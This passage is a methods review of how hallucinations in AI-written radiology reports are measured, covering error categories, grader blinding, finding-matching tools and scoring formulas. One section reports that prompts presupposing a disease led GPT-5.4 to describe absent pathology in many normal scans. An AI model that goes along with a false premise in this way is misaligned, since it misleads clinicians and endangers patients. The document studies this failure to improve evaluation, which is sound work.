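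However, the organizers decide which errors to plant and how often, so the totals don't measure how real systems perform. The rewriting can also introduce unplanned errors, which is one reason to treat the radiologists' marks as final, as Corbière and colleagues did. In an evaluation of real output, a few reports with planted errors could be used to check the graders. If the graders catch only half of the planted errors, they are probably missing many of the real ones.

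### Choosing the model's input

The Aachen models received one preselected image per case, so they did not have to search a whole scan for the problem. But they also lacked the neighboring images that a radiologist would use to decide whether a shadow was real. Their hallucination rate may therefore be higher or lower than it would be for whole scans.

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, gave models complete brain imaging studies, with every slice of each scan and a label for the scan type. A model given a complete study can also hallucinate a scan that isn't in it. An early version of the team's own model, Neuro-VL, sometimes described diffusion-weighted images, a type of MRI, when the study included none. The team then trained the model to list the scans it had received before interpreting them. Graders need a list of the model's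 inputs to catch this error.

Missing history can also cause errors. In *MRI2Rep*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes liver MRI reports without access to the patient's treatment history. Of its false positives, 34.1% came from patients who had already had an ablation, a procedure that destroys a tumor in place. The treated area can look like an active tumor on MRI. These still count as false findings, but the model might make fewer of them if a hospital supplied the history.

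The safest choice is to give the model the same information it will receive in practice. If that includes the patient's history, the organizers should also test what happens when the history is misleading.

### Prompts that assume a disease

Zhao and colleagues tested how easily a prompt can lead a model to report disease that isn't there. They trained Neuro-VL at the University of Michigan on nearly a million MRI and CT studies and compared it with a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They tested both models on 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal, half brain MRI and half head CT.

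The team randomly assigned each study one of four serious findings: extensive hemorrhage, a large infarct (tissue death from a blocked artery), an abscess, or mass effect (something pressing on the brain and displacing it). They then asked the models about that finding in three ways. A model succeeded if no part of its answer asserted a significant abnormality.

| Prompt | Example | GPT-5.4 success | Neuro-VL success |
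|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Locate and describe any abscess." | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| Assumes disease | "Locate and describe the abscess." | 64.1% | 95.6% |
| Assumes disease and names its location | "Locate and describe the abscess on the left." | 51.4% | 97.3% |

Changing "any" to "the" in the prompt nearly tripled GPT-5.4's failure rate, from 12.3% to 35.9%. When the prompt also named a location, GPT-5.4 failed in almost half of cases. Neuro-VL's failure rate stayed below 5% throughout.

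Some of the "normal" studies may have contained abnormalities that the original radiologists did not report, so a few of the responses counted as failures could be correct. Such omissions cannot explain GPT-5.4's decline, because it received the same images with each prompt.

The grading is a bigger concern. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, graded each answer three times, with the majority verdict counting, and no radiologist scored the answers. The team had compared another judge based on the same model with three clinicians, but the task was to choose the better of two reports. That comparison does not establish how well the judge detects invented disease. It might, for example, misjudge an answer that repeats the prompt's words in order to reject them. Radiologists could settle this by grading a sample of the answers.

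The comparison between the two models also needs caution, because Neuro-VL's developers ran the test and had trained their model for this kind of problem. They had paired questions based on one patient's report with another patient's scan and taught Neuro-VL to correct the resulting false assumptions. GPT-5.4 had some preparation too, because its prompt included an instruction to check whether the images supported anything that a question stated or implied. The results are better evidence that wording can mislead a capable model than that Neuro-VL would outperform GPT-5.4 in an independent comparison.

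Leading prompts can also make a model look better than it is. In a second test, the team used 246 brain MRI studies that experts had labeled as showing a glioma (a type of brain tumor) or an infarct. GPT-5.4's interpretation fit the correct diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the prompt named that diagnosis, but in only 44.5% when the prompt named the wrong one. For Neuro-VL, the figures were 95.1% and 90.2%. Prompts that named the wrong location had a similar effect, cutting success from 100% to 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and to 91.5% for Neuro-VL.

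A misleading history affected the models less than a misleading question did. To test the effect of history, the team placed symptoms, a supposed earlier finding or a doctor's suspicion before a neutral request to review the images. On the normal studies, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing disease in 73.4% to 89.1% of cases, depending on the type of history, and Neuro-VL in 94.4% to 99.7%. In one failure, GPT-5.4 received a normal brain MRI with a history of fever, headache and neurological symptoms, and described a fluid collection that suggested an infection.

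*EchoBench* (2025), which tests whether users' suggestions sway medical image models' answers, includes cruder hints, such as claims of support from medical blogs or from a friend's similar scan. A patient might write such a prompt, but a radiologist probably would not. Zhao and colleagues' wording is more realistic for testing a tool that radiologists will use, since doctors often ask about a disease they already suspect.

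Evaluators should measure the main hallucination rate with a neutral prompt and publish the prompt's exact wording. They should test leading prompts separately, on a set that includes normal studies, where any serious disease the model describes is likely to be invented.

### Readers and blinding

Li and colleagues asked two radiologists, one junior and one senior, to grade reports on 100 liver MRI cases in random order. Their model, MRI2Rep, had written 40 of the reports, and radiologists had written the other 60 during routine care. The readers saw only the images and the report, and did not know who had written each report or how many came from AI. They graded on a three-point scale, and the top two grades counted as acceptable. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports and 95% and 100% of the radiologists' reports.

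The original reports provide a baseline, but acceptance, like a RADPEER score, does not distinguish invented tumors from missed ones. On the full test set of 383 cases, the model reported at least one lesion in 31.6% of the patients whose original reports, once converted into labels, listed none.

Each case in the liver study seems to have had only one report, so the AI reports and the originals covered different patients, and part of the gap between them may reflect harder cases. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by having every reader grade all six reports for each patient. The liver readers also had no treatment history, so they could have mistaken an ablated tumor for an active one, as the model did.

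Li and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the two readers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, but this figure cannot be right given the paper's acceptance rates. The readers accepted 75% and 70% of one group of 40 reports, so they disagreed on at least two of them. They accepted 95% and 100% of the other 60, so they disagreed on at least three more. They therefore gave the same grade to at most 95 of the 100 reports. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can never be higher than the raw share of agreement, which is at most 0.95 here.

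The result is also weak evidence about models that write freely. MRI2Rep chooses from 24 codes for lesion types, locations, quantities and the like, and a program turns the codes into sentences. MRI2Rep can report a tumor that is not there, but it cannot invent a conversation with a physician, as MedVersa did in Seoul.

Readers can often guess who wrote a report even without its label. In the Seoul study, the radiologists' reports were very short and MedGemma's were very long. The other models' median lengths were 10 words for AIRead, 19 for MAIRA-2, 32 for Lingshu and 46 for MedVersa. A reader who noticed the pattern could have recognized MedGemma's reports and made a good guess about many of the others. All three readers were also authors of the study, so they knew what it was comparing. This doesn't show that they graded unfairly, but it did weaken the blinding.

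A report's style can also reveal that AI wrote it. In *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025), people who compared reports without knowing their source said that GPT-4's were too detailed about normal anatomy, too structured and not brief enough. These traits are not errors, but a reader who recognizes them may look harder for hallucinations or trust the text more because it seems thorough.

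*A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) measured how well blinding works by asking radiologists to tell AI-written ultrasound reports from human ones. They were right 85% of the time when the AI reports were unedited. After editing, their accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. But editing isn't a good solution for a hallucination study, because an editor may remove the errors that the graders are supposed to find.

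Li and colleagues instead wrote several versions of each sentence template, based on the style of 2,000 real reports from the same hospital, so that repeated phrases would not identify the AI. The two radiologists said they had no systematic way of spotting its reports. This is encouraging, but a test of whether they could spot them would be stronger evidence.

Free-text reports would need a program to rewrite them in one style, and the rewriting could add or remove errors. Jeong and colleagues had 13 radiologists check 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. The radiologists found a difference that could change the patient's care in only 1.2% of pairs. This is a good result for most purposes, but it is four times the 0.3% hallucination rate that the Seoul team reported for AIRead. Jeong and colleagues rewrote only human-written reports, so the risk for AI drafts may differ.

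An easier safeguard is to leave the texts alone and ask readers to guess the author of each report after they have graded it. If they guess much better than chance, the evaluators should publish the accuracy of the guesses beside the hallucination rate and not describe the reading simply as blinded.

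## Counting errors by category

Radiologists can count a report's errors in fixed categories instead of giving the whole report one grade, as they do in RADPEER. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides the most widely used set of categories, along with radiologists' error counts for 200 chest X-ray reports. PhysioNet, the website that hosts the dataset, lists 232 publications that cite it, and several teams have built automated scores around its categories.

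### The ReXVal scheme

ReXVal has six categories. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Category | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | "No pneumothorax." | "Small pneumothorax." |
| Omission | "Mild cardiomegaly. Small effusion." | "Mild cardiomegaly." |
| Wrong location | "Left rib fracture." | "Right rib fracture." |
| Wrong severity | "Mild cardiomegaly." | "Severe cardiomegaly." |
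| Comparison absent from the reference | "Small effusion." | "Small effusion, unchanged." |
| Omitted comparison | "Effusion, larger than before." | "Effusion." |

The radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, so each of them gave every report twelve numbers.

Experts judge all six categories against the reference report, not the X-ray, so a false finding in ReXVal is only a finding that the reference doesn't support. The comparison category also differs from the Seoul definition of hallucination, which depends on what the model received. If a model with no access to an earlier X-ray writes "unchanged" and the same statement happens to be in the reference, ReXVal records no error. If a model correctly describes a change from an earlier X-ray it did receive, ReXVal still records an error when the change isn't in the reference.

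Yu and colleagues randomly selected 50 studies from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. They paired each study's original report, which served as the reference, with four candidate reports. Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators, saw the reference with the four candidates below it in random order. They did not know where the candidates came from.

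The candidates are real reports about other patients. For each of four automated measures, the team chose the MIMIC-CXR training report that scored highest against the reference. The dataset's description calls the candidates "automatically generated" and explains only later that they were retrieved. Other papers often describe them as AI-generated without that explanation, as *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) does.

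The word "generated" was partly justified, because some report-writing systems of the time worked by choosing an existing report to fit a new image. But those systems had to choose using only the image, while the ReXVal search had the large advantage of comparing against the correct report.

Yu and colleagues had good reasons for this design. Radiologists can identify specific errors more easily in a report that is roughly right, and a wrong report with a high automated score reveals a weakness in that score. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the candidate reports are relatively good and may not represent generated reports that differ more from the reference.

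### Uncertainty, grammar and corrections

The ReXVal categories don't cover how certain a report sounds. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) added two categories for this, one for uncertainty that appears only in the candidate and one for uncertainty that the candidate leaves out. A candidate that says "pneumonia" where the reference says that a patch may be pneumonia has the second kind of error. With only the six original categories, one grader might call this a false finding and another might not count it.

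RadEvalX also contains real model output, with one report by the model M2Tr for each of 100 chest X-ray studies, 80 abnormal and 20 normal. Two board-certified radiologists, working from the text alone, independently listed the positive findings in each reference report, compared them with M2Tr's report and counted the errors. They then discussed each report until they agreed.

Calamida and colleagues say that the radiologists often gave different scores at first, but the dataset contains only the counts they agreed on, so users can't see where they differed. The counts also don't describe M2Tr's typical performance, because the team deliberately selected reports with low, middling and high automated scores.

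*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger collection, RadEvalExpert. It has 208 references, each with three model-written candidates, for a total of 624 candidates. The models are CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and one released with the CheXpert-Plus dataset. Of the references, 148 are findings sections and 60 are impressions, whereas ReXVal covered only impressions.

RadEvalExpert keeps the six ReXVal categories and adds a seventh for poor grammar or an inarticulate report. ReXVal needed this category less because radiologists had written all its candidates. Garbled text isn't a hallucination, so evaluators should leave this category out of any total meant to measure factual errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) used 148 of the studies and found that false findings and omissions were the most frequent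 errors.

Tian, Hartung and colleagues (2023), in *ReFiSco*, asked radiologists to correct reports instead of sorting errors into categories. Four radiologists each looked at 60 chest X-rays with one report per X-ray. The report came at random from one of two retrieval-based models or from the original radiologist, and the graders did not know which. They could delete a line, rewrite it or insert a new one. They also gave every line one of five severity levels:

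- No error
- Not actionable
- Actionable nonurgent error
- Urgent error
- Emergent error

Because the graders had the X-ray, they could remove a finding that was not visible in the image, even if a reference report would have supported it. Their corrections also show what they thought the report should have said, which an error count does not.

Huang and colleagues, whose FineRadScore tool imitates this process, give two reasons for working line by line. The number of incorrect lines indicates how much time a radiologist would need to fix the report, and the severity levels indicate the possible consequences for the patient. A report with one emergent error may be quick to fix, but that error could endanger the patient if it is missed.

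Graders using the original ReFiSco instructions had to mark any invented comparison with an earlier scan as "not actionable," which grouped these hallucinations with other harmless errors. For a second version, Huang and colleagues added an "invalid comparison" level. Two radiologists used this version to grade AI-written reports on 100 studies from only 14 patients. If a line contained both an invented comparison and another error, they graded only the other error. The number of lines marked "invalid comparison" is therefore a minimum for the number that contained an invented comparison.

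Lines also vary in how much they contain. One radiologist might insert "No focal consolidation. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." as three lines, while another puts the same content into one sentence. A radiologist can also fix a wrong line either by rewriting it or by deleting it and inserting a new one. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 often rewrote a line where the radiologist had deleted and inserted, although both methods could produce the same final text.

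### Two ways to count the constructed reports

Categories have a similar problem, as the constructed pair of reports shows. The reference reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." The candidate reads "Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Right lower lobe pneumonia. Unchanged from the prior film."

Two of the errors are easy to classify with the ReXVal scheme. The pneumonia is a false finding, and "unchanged from the prior film" is a comparison absent from the reference. The effusion is harder to classify. One grader might treat it as the same effusion described in the reference, with the wrong side and amount. Another might treat an effusion on the right as a different finding, and so record one false finding and one missed finding.

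| Category | Same effusion, wrong details | Two different effusions |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 1 (pneumonia) | 2 (pneumonia, right effusion) |
| Omission | 0 | 1 (left effusion) |
| Wrong location | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong severity | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison absent from the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Omitted comparison | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** |

Both graders find the same four errors, but the first classifies one as a false finding and the second classifies two. An evaluator who reports only false findings as hallucinations would therefore get twice the rate from the second grader.

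The totals match only because the candidate gets exactly two details of the effusion wrong. If it had said "small right pleural effusion," the severity would be correct and the first grader would count three errors, while the second would still count four. Organizers therefore need a rule for when two descriptions refer to the same finding, even if they plan to publish only the total.

Graders also need a rule for negative findings. The candidate report does not mention the reference report's "no pneumothorax." The RadEvalX radiologists listed only positive findings from the reference, so they would probably not count this as an omission. A stricter grader would count it, bringing the total to five errors under either reading of the effusion.

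With ReFiSco's method, a radiologist who agreed with the reference could rewrite the effusion line and delete the last two lines, making three corrections. If the radiologist instead deleted the effusion line and inserted a new one, the total would be four. Three of the candidate's four lines are wrong either way, so in this example the number of corrections depends on how the radiologist edits, but the number of wrong lines does not.

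### Longer reports have more errors

A report that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RaTEScore* that ReXVal's raw error counts are therefore unfair to longer reports. They found that ReXVal reports of fewer than 10 words commonly had no errors, while those of more than 25 words had more than three on average.

Two candidate reports that both averaged 1.33 errors across the six radiologists illustrate the problem. The first is a single sentence about a breathing tube, and its only claim is wrong. It places the tip about 3.5 cm from the carina, where the windpipe divides, but the reference report places it within 1 cm and notes that the radiologist discussed this with another doctor. The second candidate is much longer and correctly reports an enlarged heart, raised pressure in the veins of the lungs and the collapse of two lobes of the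 right lung. Its mistakes are a small part of the report, but it has the same average error count as the first.

Zhao and colleagues describe the longer candidate report as having more than ten errors, which is hard to reconcile with its text, because it repeats most of the reference report's main findings. The pair is a better example of how widely two reports can differ in the number of opportunities for error.

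Other results support the link between length and error counts. Schwartz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.546 between ReXVal error counts and report length alone. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues' automated score, which analyzes the medical content, had a slightly lower correlation of 0.527 on the same dataset.

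The link is weaker for reports that AI models wrote. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, added up the number of findings in each candidate report and its reference, without checking whether any were correct. This sum alone correlated with the total number of errors at 0.288 in RadEvalX and 0.261 in RadEvalExpert.

The counts are still valid, because a long report with five errors gives a radiologist more to fix than a short report with one. A complete count also includes omissions, so a model can't always improve its total by writing less. But if an evaluator counts only false findings, a model that reports almost nothing will look excellent. In the Seoul study, a raw count of false statements would have favored AIRead's very short reports over MedGemma's long ones, even if the two models had been equally reliable per statement.

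Zhao and colleagues' solution was to normalize the error counts by dividing them by the number of errors that could have occurred. For a new test set called RaTE-Eval, two radiologists compared pairs of single sentences from reports on nine types of imaging. They counted errors in the six ReXVal categories and divided by the number of findings in the reference sentence, which the team defined as the number of "potential errors."

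This denominator does not suit every kind of error. The constructed reference has three findings and the candidate has four errors, so the normalized score would be 4/3, or 133%. The invented pneumonia and the invented comparison have no counterpart in the reference, and a model can add any number of errors like these without changing the denominator.

Zhao and colleagues did not count errors in whole paragraphs because they considered it too difficult for people to find every error in a long text. Instead, radiologists estimated the share of correct diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from RADPEER. Results from Corbière and colleagues suggest that this concern was justified. When they planted five to seven errors in a CT report, radiologists recorded an average of only 4.2 per reading. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists reported only three errors that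 weren't there. Counts for long reports are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Another approach is to compare only reports about the same image. Patients with complicated conditions tend to have longer reports and give a model more chances to make mistakes, so a ranking across patients partly reflects how complicated their conditions were. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this by comparing each candidate report in ReXVal only with the other three for the same X-ray. This controls for the difficulty of the case, but not for differences in length between the candidates.

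### Counts without reasons

ReXVal records how many errors each radiologist found in each category, but not which words were wrong or why an error mattered. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReEvalMed* that the counts are therefore a weak basis for judging automated scores, because they don't show the radiologists' reasoning. For example, a radiologist who enters "1" under "wrong location, significant" might mean that the error could lead to an operation on the wrong side, or only that it could cause an unnecessary follow-up scan.

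The missing detail also makes disagreements hard to interpret. Li and colleagues measured how closely the six radiologists' counts matched by averaging the Pearson correlations between every pair of radiologists. They did this separately for the candidates that each of the four automated measures selected. A value of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell together perfectly.

| Category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
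|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Omission | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison absent from the reference | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

These figures are low, especially for insignificant errors, but they do not show whether the radiologists disagreed about the facts or only about the categories. Two radiologists who scored the hypothetical effusion in the two ways described above would differ in four categories despite spotting the same mistake. Some kinds of error may also be rare, and correlations are unreliable when most of the counts are zero.

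Line anchoring would resolve part of this uncertainty. The grader attaches each error to the line of the report where it occurs, so organizers can see whether two graders are describing the same error. Corbière and colleagues' radiologists did this for 94.5% of the 1,582 errors they recorded. Omissions are harder to anchor because the missing finding has no line of its own in the candidate report. They made up 9% of the errors, but only 5.5% of all errors had no anchor, so the radiologists must have found a line for at least some omissions. An evaluation that uses a reference report could attach omissions to the relevant line of the reference instead.

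Anchors show where an error is but not why it matters, so Li and colleagues built a set of 400 report pairs with written explanations. A language model rewrote real chest X-ray reports to introduce an error of a chosen kind, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the pairs contain a clinically significant error and half an insignificant one.

In one pair, the rewritten report places an abnormality at the top of both lungs instead of only the right. According to the explanation, this could make a patient's lung cancer seem more advanced and lead doctors to abandon potentially curative surgery. In another pair, the rewritten report omits the word "right" from its description of a minor change at the edge of the lung. This error is considered tolerable because a doctor can easily identify the side from the images. Both errors concern location, and a count alone would not show why the clinicians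 treated them differently.

Li and colleagues also consider the six ReXVal categories too coarse. The categories have no clear place for a wrong measurement, a mistaken description of a mass's edges or a contradiction within a report. Their scheme has 12 aspects, including size and distance, uncertainty, negation and internal contradiction. It separately classifies differences as omissions, fabrications or inaccuracies, which is useful because fabricating a location and omitting one are different mistakes. Two of the aspects, typing errors and writing style, matter for a hallucination count only if they change the meaning.

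A grading scheme with more categories still needs a counting rule. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) also uses 12 aspects, and it instructs the language model that grades reports to assign each error to exactly one. This prevents the model from listing the same error under two aspects, but it leaves open whether an effusion reported on the wrong side and in the wrong amount is one error or two.

A practical record has one row for each mistake rather than one number for each category. Each row lists the relevant lines in the candidate and the reference, the category, the clinical significance and a short reason. For the constructed effusion, the reason might be "right instead of left, moderate instead of small." If the organizers later change their counting rule, they can recount the effusion without asking the radiologist to reread the report.

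## Matching findings and grading each match

The effusion in the constructed reports can count as one finding with the wrong details or as two separate findings. Graders can settle such cases by splitting both reports into single findings, matching the findings that concern the same thing, and grading each match. Corbière and colleagues wrote detailed rules for this as part of RadMatch, the automated tool they released in September 2026. RadMatch uses a language model for most of the steps, but a radiologist could apply the same rules by hand.

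### Splitting the reports

Corbière and colleagues define a finding as the smallest unit of a report that can have a clinical consequence. "No pleural or pericardial effusion" becomes two findings, because the report could be right about one effusion and wrong about the other. Pneumonia and the signs that define it count as one finding, as does one disease at several sites in the same organ. An abnormality that appears in both the findings section and the impression counts once. If the two sections differ in certainty, RadMatch keeps the impression's wording, because the referring doctor acts on the impression.

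Splitting a report into findings too finely inflates the error count. The team took the 20 ReXVal reports on which RadMatch's count differed most from the radiologists' and used a language model to identify the main cause of each difference. In four reports, the cause it identified was that RadMatch had split one clinical judgment into several findings and so counted too many errors.

RadMatch labels each finding as normal or abnormal and records its side, any measurements and any change since an earlier scan. It also assigns one of four tiers of clinical significance:

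- Critical: life-threatening, so the doctor needs to know within minutes.
- Urgent: needs attention within hours or days.
- Notable: needs follow-up, more tests or treatment.
- Routine: needs no action.

The first three tiers count as significant. The tier can depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pneumothorax" is routine on a screening X-ray but critical after an injury, when the doctor is checking for a pneumothorax.

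### Matching the findings

Two findings match if they concern the same organ or structure and the same abnormality, even if one report lists the abnormality as present and the other lists it as absent. A match means only that the grader should compare the two findings, not that the reports agree.

One finding can match several others. In an example from Corbière and colleagues, the reference report describes "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" and the candidate report describes a small right effusion and a moderate left one. Both of the candidate's findings match the single finding in the reference. The candidate is penalized only for calling the right effusion small, not for describing each side separately.

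Several rules stop graders from counting one mistake twice. "Moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lung tissue) matches "no pulmonary edema," so graders count the contradiction as one status error rather than an omission plus an unsupported finding. A finding reported on the wrong side also matches, unless the other report has a better counterpart. If the reference describes an opacity in each lung and the candidate describes only the left one, graders match the left opacities and count the right one as an omission.

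Matching also helps to separate misread findings from invented ones. If the reference reports a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung and the candidate reports a bulla (an air-filled space within the lung) in the same place, the two findings match, and the candidate has the wrong diagnosis. Under the Aachen definition, graders would have had to decide whether the bulla was a fabricated finding.

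A normal statement should match a finding only if it denies that finding, because a broad statement could otherwise seem to contradict almost anything. "Lungs clear" matches a lung nodule because it denies that the nodule is there, but "No bowel obstruction" does not match colitis, because a bowel can be inflamed without being blocked. Radiologists reviewing 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of RadMatch's matches, although they saw its answers before giving their own.

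In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice about contradictions. Their tool never matches two statements that cannot both be true, so "effusion" and "no effusion" earn no credit. They were worried about scores that give contradictory sentences partial credit for sharing most of their words. In a test, RadSEM scored a rewrite with the same meaning above one with the opposite meaning in 597 of 599 sets of reports.

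RadMatch avoids the same problem by giving a match no credit until the grader has compared the details. Its advantage is that its record shows that the reports contradict each other about an effusion, whereas RadSEM lists two unmatched statements.

### Grading the details

RadMatch compares ten attributes within each match. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the candidate is partly right. In the table, the reference's version comes before the arrow and the candidate's after it.

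| Attribute | Major error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Edema → no edema | None, because a reversal is always major |
| Location | Nodule in the right lower lobe → right middle lobe | Right middle lobe atelectasis → atelectasis |
| Laterality | Left effusion → right effusion | Small, harmless left kidney stone → right kidney stone |
| Extent | Several metastases → one metastasis | Fluid in the abdomen and pelvis → fluid in the abdomen |
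| Grade | Mild → severe | Mild → moderate |
| Appearance | Mass with spiky edges → smooth mass | Hazy → ill-defined |
| Diagnosis | Pneumonia → atelectasis | Centrilobular emphysema → emphysema |
| Certainty | Rib fracture → possible rib fracture | No pneumothorax → no definite pneumothorax |
| Comparison | Worsening → stable | Improving → stable |
| Measurement | 4 cm mass → 3 cm mass | 4 mm lung nodule → lung nodule with no size |

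Leaving out a detail is usually a minor error, but it is a major one if doctors need the detail, such as the size of a mass. Adding a detail is an error only if the detail is a new clinical claim, such as a complication.

Under that last rule, a model isn't penalized for inventing a nodule's size if the reference mentions the nodule without giving its size. The Seoul team would have counted the invented size as a hallucination.

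Each match or unmatched finding then gets one of five verdicts, which Corbière and colleagues adapted from a 1993 scheme for evaluating software that extracts information from text:

- Correct: the matched findings have no differences that count as errors.
- Partial: they have only minor differences.
- Incorrect: they have a major difference, or the candidate hedges a critical finding that the reference states firmly.
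- Missing: a finding in the reference has no match.
- Spurious: a finding in the candidate has no match, so it is unsupported.

### From verdicts to error counts

RadMatch counts errors by finding rather than by attribute, so an effusion reported on the wrong side and in the wrong amount is one error. A partial match is not an error. A missing finding counts as an error unless it is a routine normal statement, and a spurious finding counts only if it reports an abnormality.

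An error takes the highest tier of the findings involved. If a candidate denies an urgent pulmonary edema, the error is urgent, even though "no pulmonary edema" might be a routine statement on its own. The main result is the number of significant errors per report:

> Significant errors = missed findings + unsupported findings

RadMatch also calculates two proportions:

> Recall = significant reference findings that the candidate conveys without a major error ÷ all significant reference findings
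>
> Precision = significant candidate findings that match without a major error ÷ all significant candidate findings

For precision, the denominator leaves out normal statements that have no counterpart in the reference.

The names "missed" and "unsupported" can mislead anyone counting hallucinations, because "missed" includes significant reference findings that the candidate got wrong as well as those it left out. Suppose the candidate includes a fabricated pneumothorax where the reference has "no pneumothorax." The error counts as unsupported on a screening X-ray, where the reference's statement is routine, but as missed after an injury, where that statement is critical. Evaluators therefore have to go back to the individual matches to count fabricated findings.

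### Findings the reference does not mention

RadMatch treats an abnormality as absent if it appears only in the candidate report. This is usually a fair guess for serious abnormalities, because radiologists have good reason to report them. The rule also means that different graders will handle the finding in the same way.

Some of the errors counted this way are not real errors. On one chest CT, RadMatch counted four significant errors in a report by the model NV-Reason-CT. Three were findings that the reference did not mention: an enlarged heart, a widened main pulmonary artery and a catheter running through the esophagus into the stomach. The fourth was a real contradiction. The model's report stated that no lymph nodes in the center of the chest were enlarged, while the reference described one of 13 mm.

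The patient had a breathing tube, and patients with one often have a feeding tube too, so the catheter may well have been there. Corbière and colleagues point out that a radiologist who thinks it was can find that entry in the record and overrule it. The images could settle all three cases, so graders who have access to them should check at least the significant unsupported findings before calling them fabricated.

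RadMatch applies a looser standard to statements that something is normal. If the candidate report includes "no rib fracture" and the reference doesn't mention the ribs, RadMatch doesn't count the statement as an error, even if a rib is broken. A model can therefore add unsupported normal statements without raising its error count, as long as the reference doesn't contradict them.

### The constructed reports

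The reference reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." The candidate reads "Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Right lower lobe pneumonia. Unchanged from the prior film."

If this is an ordinary X-ray with no stated reason for the exam, then under RadMatch's rules both effusions and the enlarged heart are notable, and "no pneumothorax" is routine. We also assume the pneumonia is urgent and "unchanged" applies to all of the candidate's findings, since it isn't a finding by itself.

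| Reference | Candidate | Differences | Verdict | Significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left effusion | Moderate right effusion | Laterality (major), grade (minor), comparison (minor) | Incorrect | Yes, missed |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | Comparison (minor) | Partial | No |
| No pneumothorax | None | None to grade | Missing | No |
| None | Right lower lobe pneumonia | None to grade | Spurious | Yes, unsupported |

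The candidate has two significant errors, compared with four errors under the ReXVal categories. It conveys one of the two significant findings in the reference, so its recall is 1/2. Only one of its three significant findings, the enlarged heart, is right, so its precision is 1/3.

Only the pneumonia counts as unsupported, although the Aachen graders would also have called the effusion on the right a hallucination. Precision reflects both mistakes. The invented comparison is the only hallucination under the Seoul definition, but it doesn't add to the error count because RadMatch treats it as a minor difference.

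The result also depends on the reason for the exam. If the patient had come in after a car accident, "no pneumothorax" would be critical, and leaving it out would be a third significant error. Recall would fall to 1/3, while precision would stay the same.

### Checking each sentence against the other report

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, used a simpler method called RadFact to evaluate their report-writing model. RadFact turns each report into a list of sentences with at most one finding each. A language model then checks for entailment, meaning whether a sentence must be true if the other report is true. It does this in both directions:

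> Logical precision = candidate sentences that follow from the reference ÷ all candidate sentences
>
> Logical recall = reference sentences that follow from the candidate ÷ all reference sentences

This method also works when the reports split findings differently. For example, "left pleural effusion" follows from "bilateral pleural effusions," and the bilateral statement follows from a left and a right effusion together.

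MAIRA-2 had a RadFact logical precision of 52.9% and a logical recall of 48.2% on the MIMIC-CXR test set. The 47.1% of its sentences that failed were not necessarily false, because a sentence, even a normal statement, fails if the other report contradicts it or doesn't address it. RadFact therefore penalizes more unmatched statements than RadMatch, which ignores routine normal statements that appear in only one report.

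If RadFact checks all four sentences in the constructed candidate, only "mild cardiomegaly" follows from the reference, so logical precision is 1/4. Logical recall is 1/3 because the candidate gets the effusion wrong and does not mention a pneumothorax. RadFact has no error types, so it marks the effusion on the wrong side, the invented pneumonia and the invented comparison the same way. A developer would learn that three sentences failed, but not that one of them had the right abnormality on the wrong side.

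Some sentences may never be checked, because RadFact instructs the language model that splits reports to remove clinical interpretation, such as "highly suggestive of pneumonia." When Bannur and colleagues applied this step to real reports, it removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. Most were probably tentative explanations for an opacity, so a flat statement like "right lower lobe pneumonia" might survive. If it were removed, the constructed candidate's logical precision would rise from 1/4 to 1/3 because the invented disease would not be checked.

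Bannur and colleagues argue that RadFact can check any kind of sentence, while tools with fixed error categories would miss an invented reference to a side view. But an example in their splitting instructions removes a sentence saying that the X-rays were taken "in the upright and lateral positions." RadSEM similarly removes comparisons with earlier scans before scoring a report. These steps make sense for comparing what two reports say about the image, but they delete the kinds of statements that the Seoul team counted as hallucinations.

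### Reducing a report to one score

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) also matches findings and grades their details, but combines the results into a single score for each report. A perfect report scores 1. If the reference contains significant abnormalities, a report that calls everything normal scores 0, and one whose weighted errors exceed its correct findings scores below 0.

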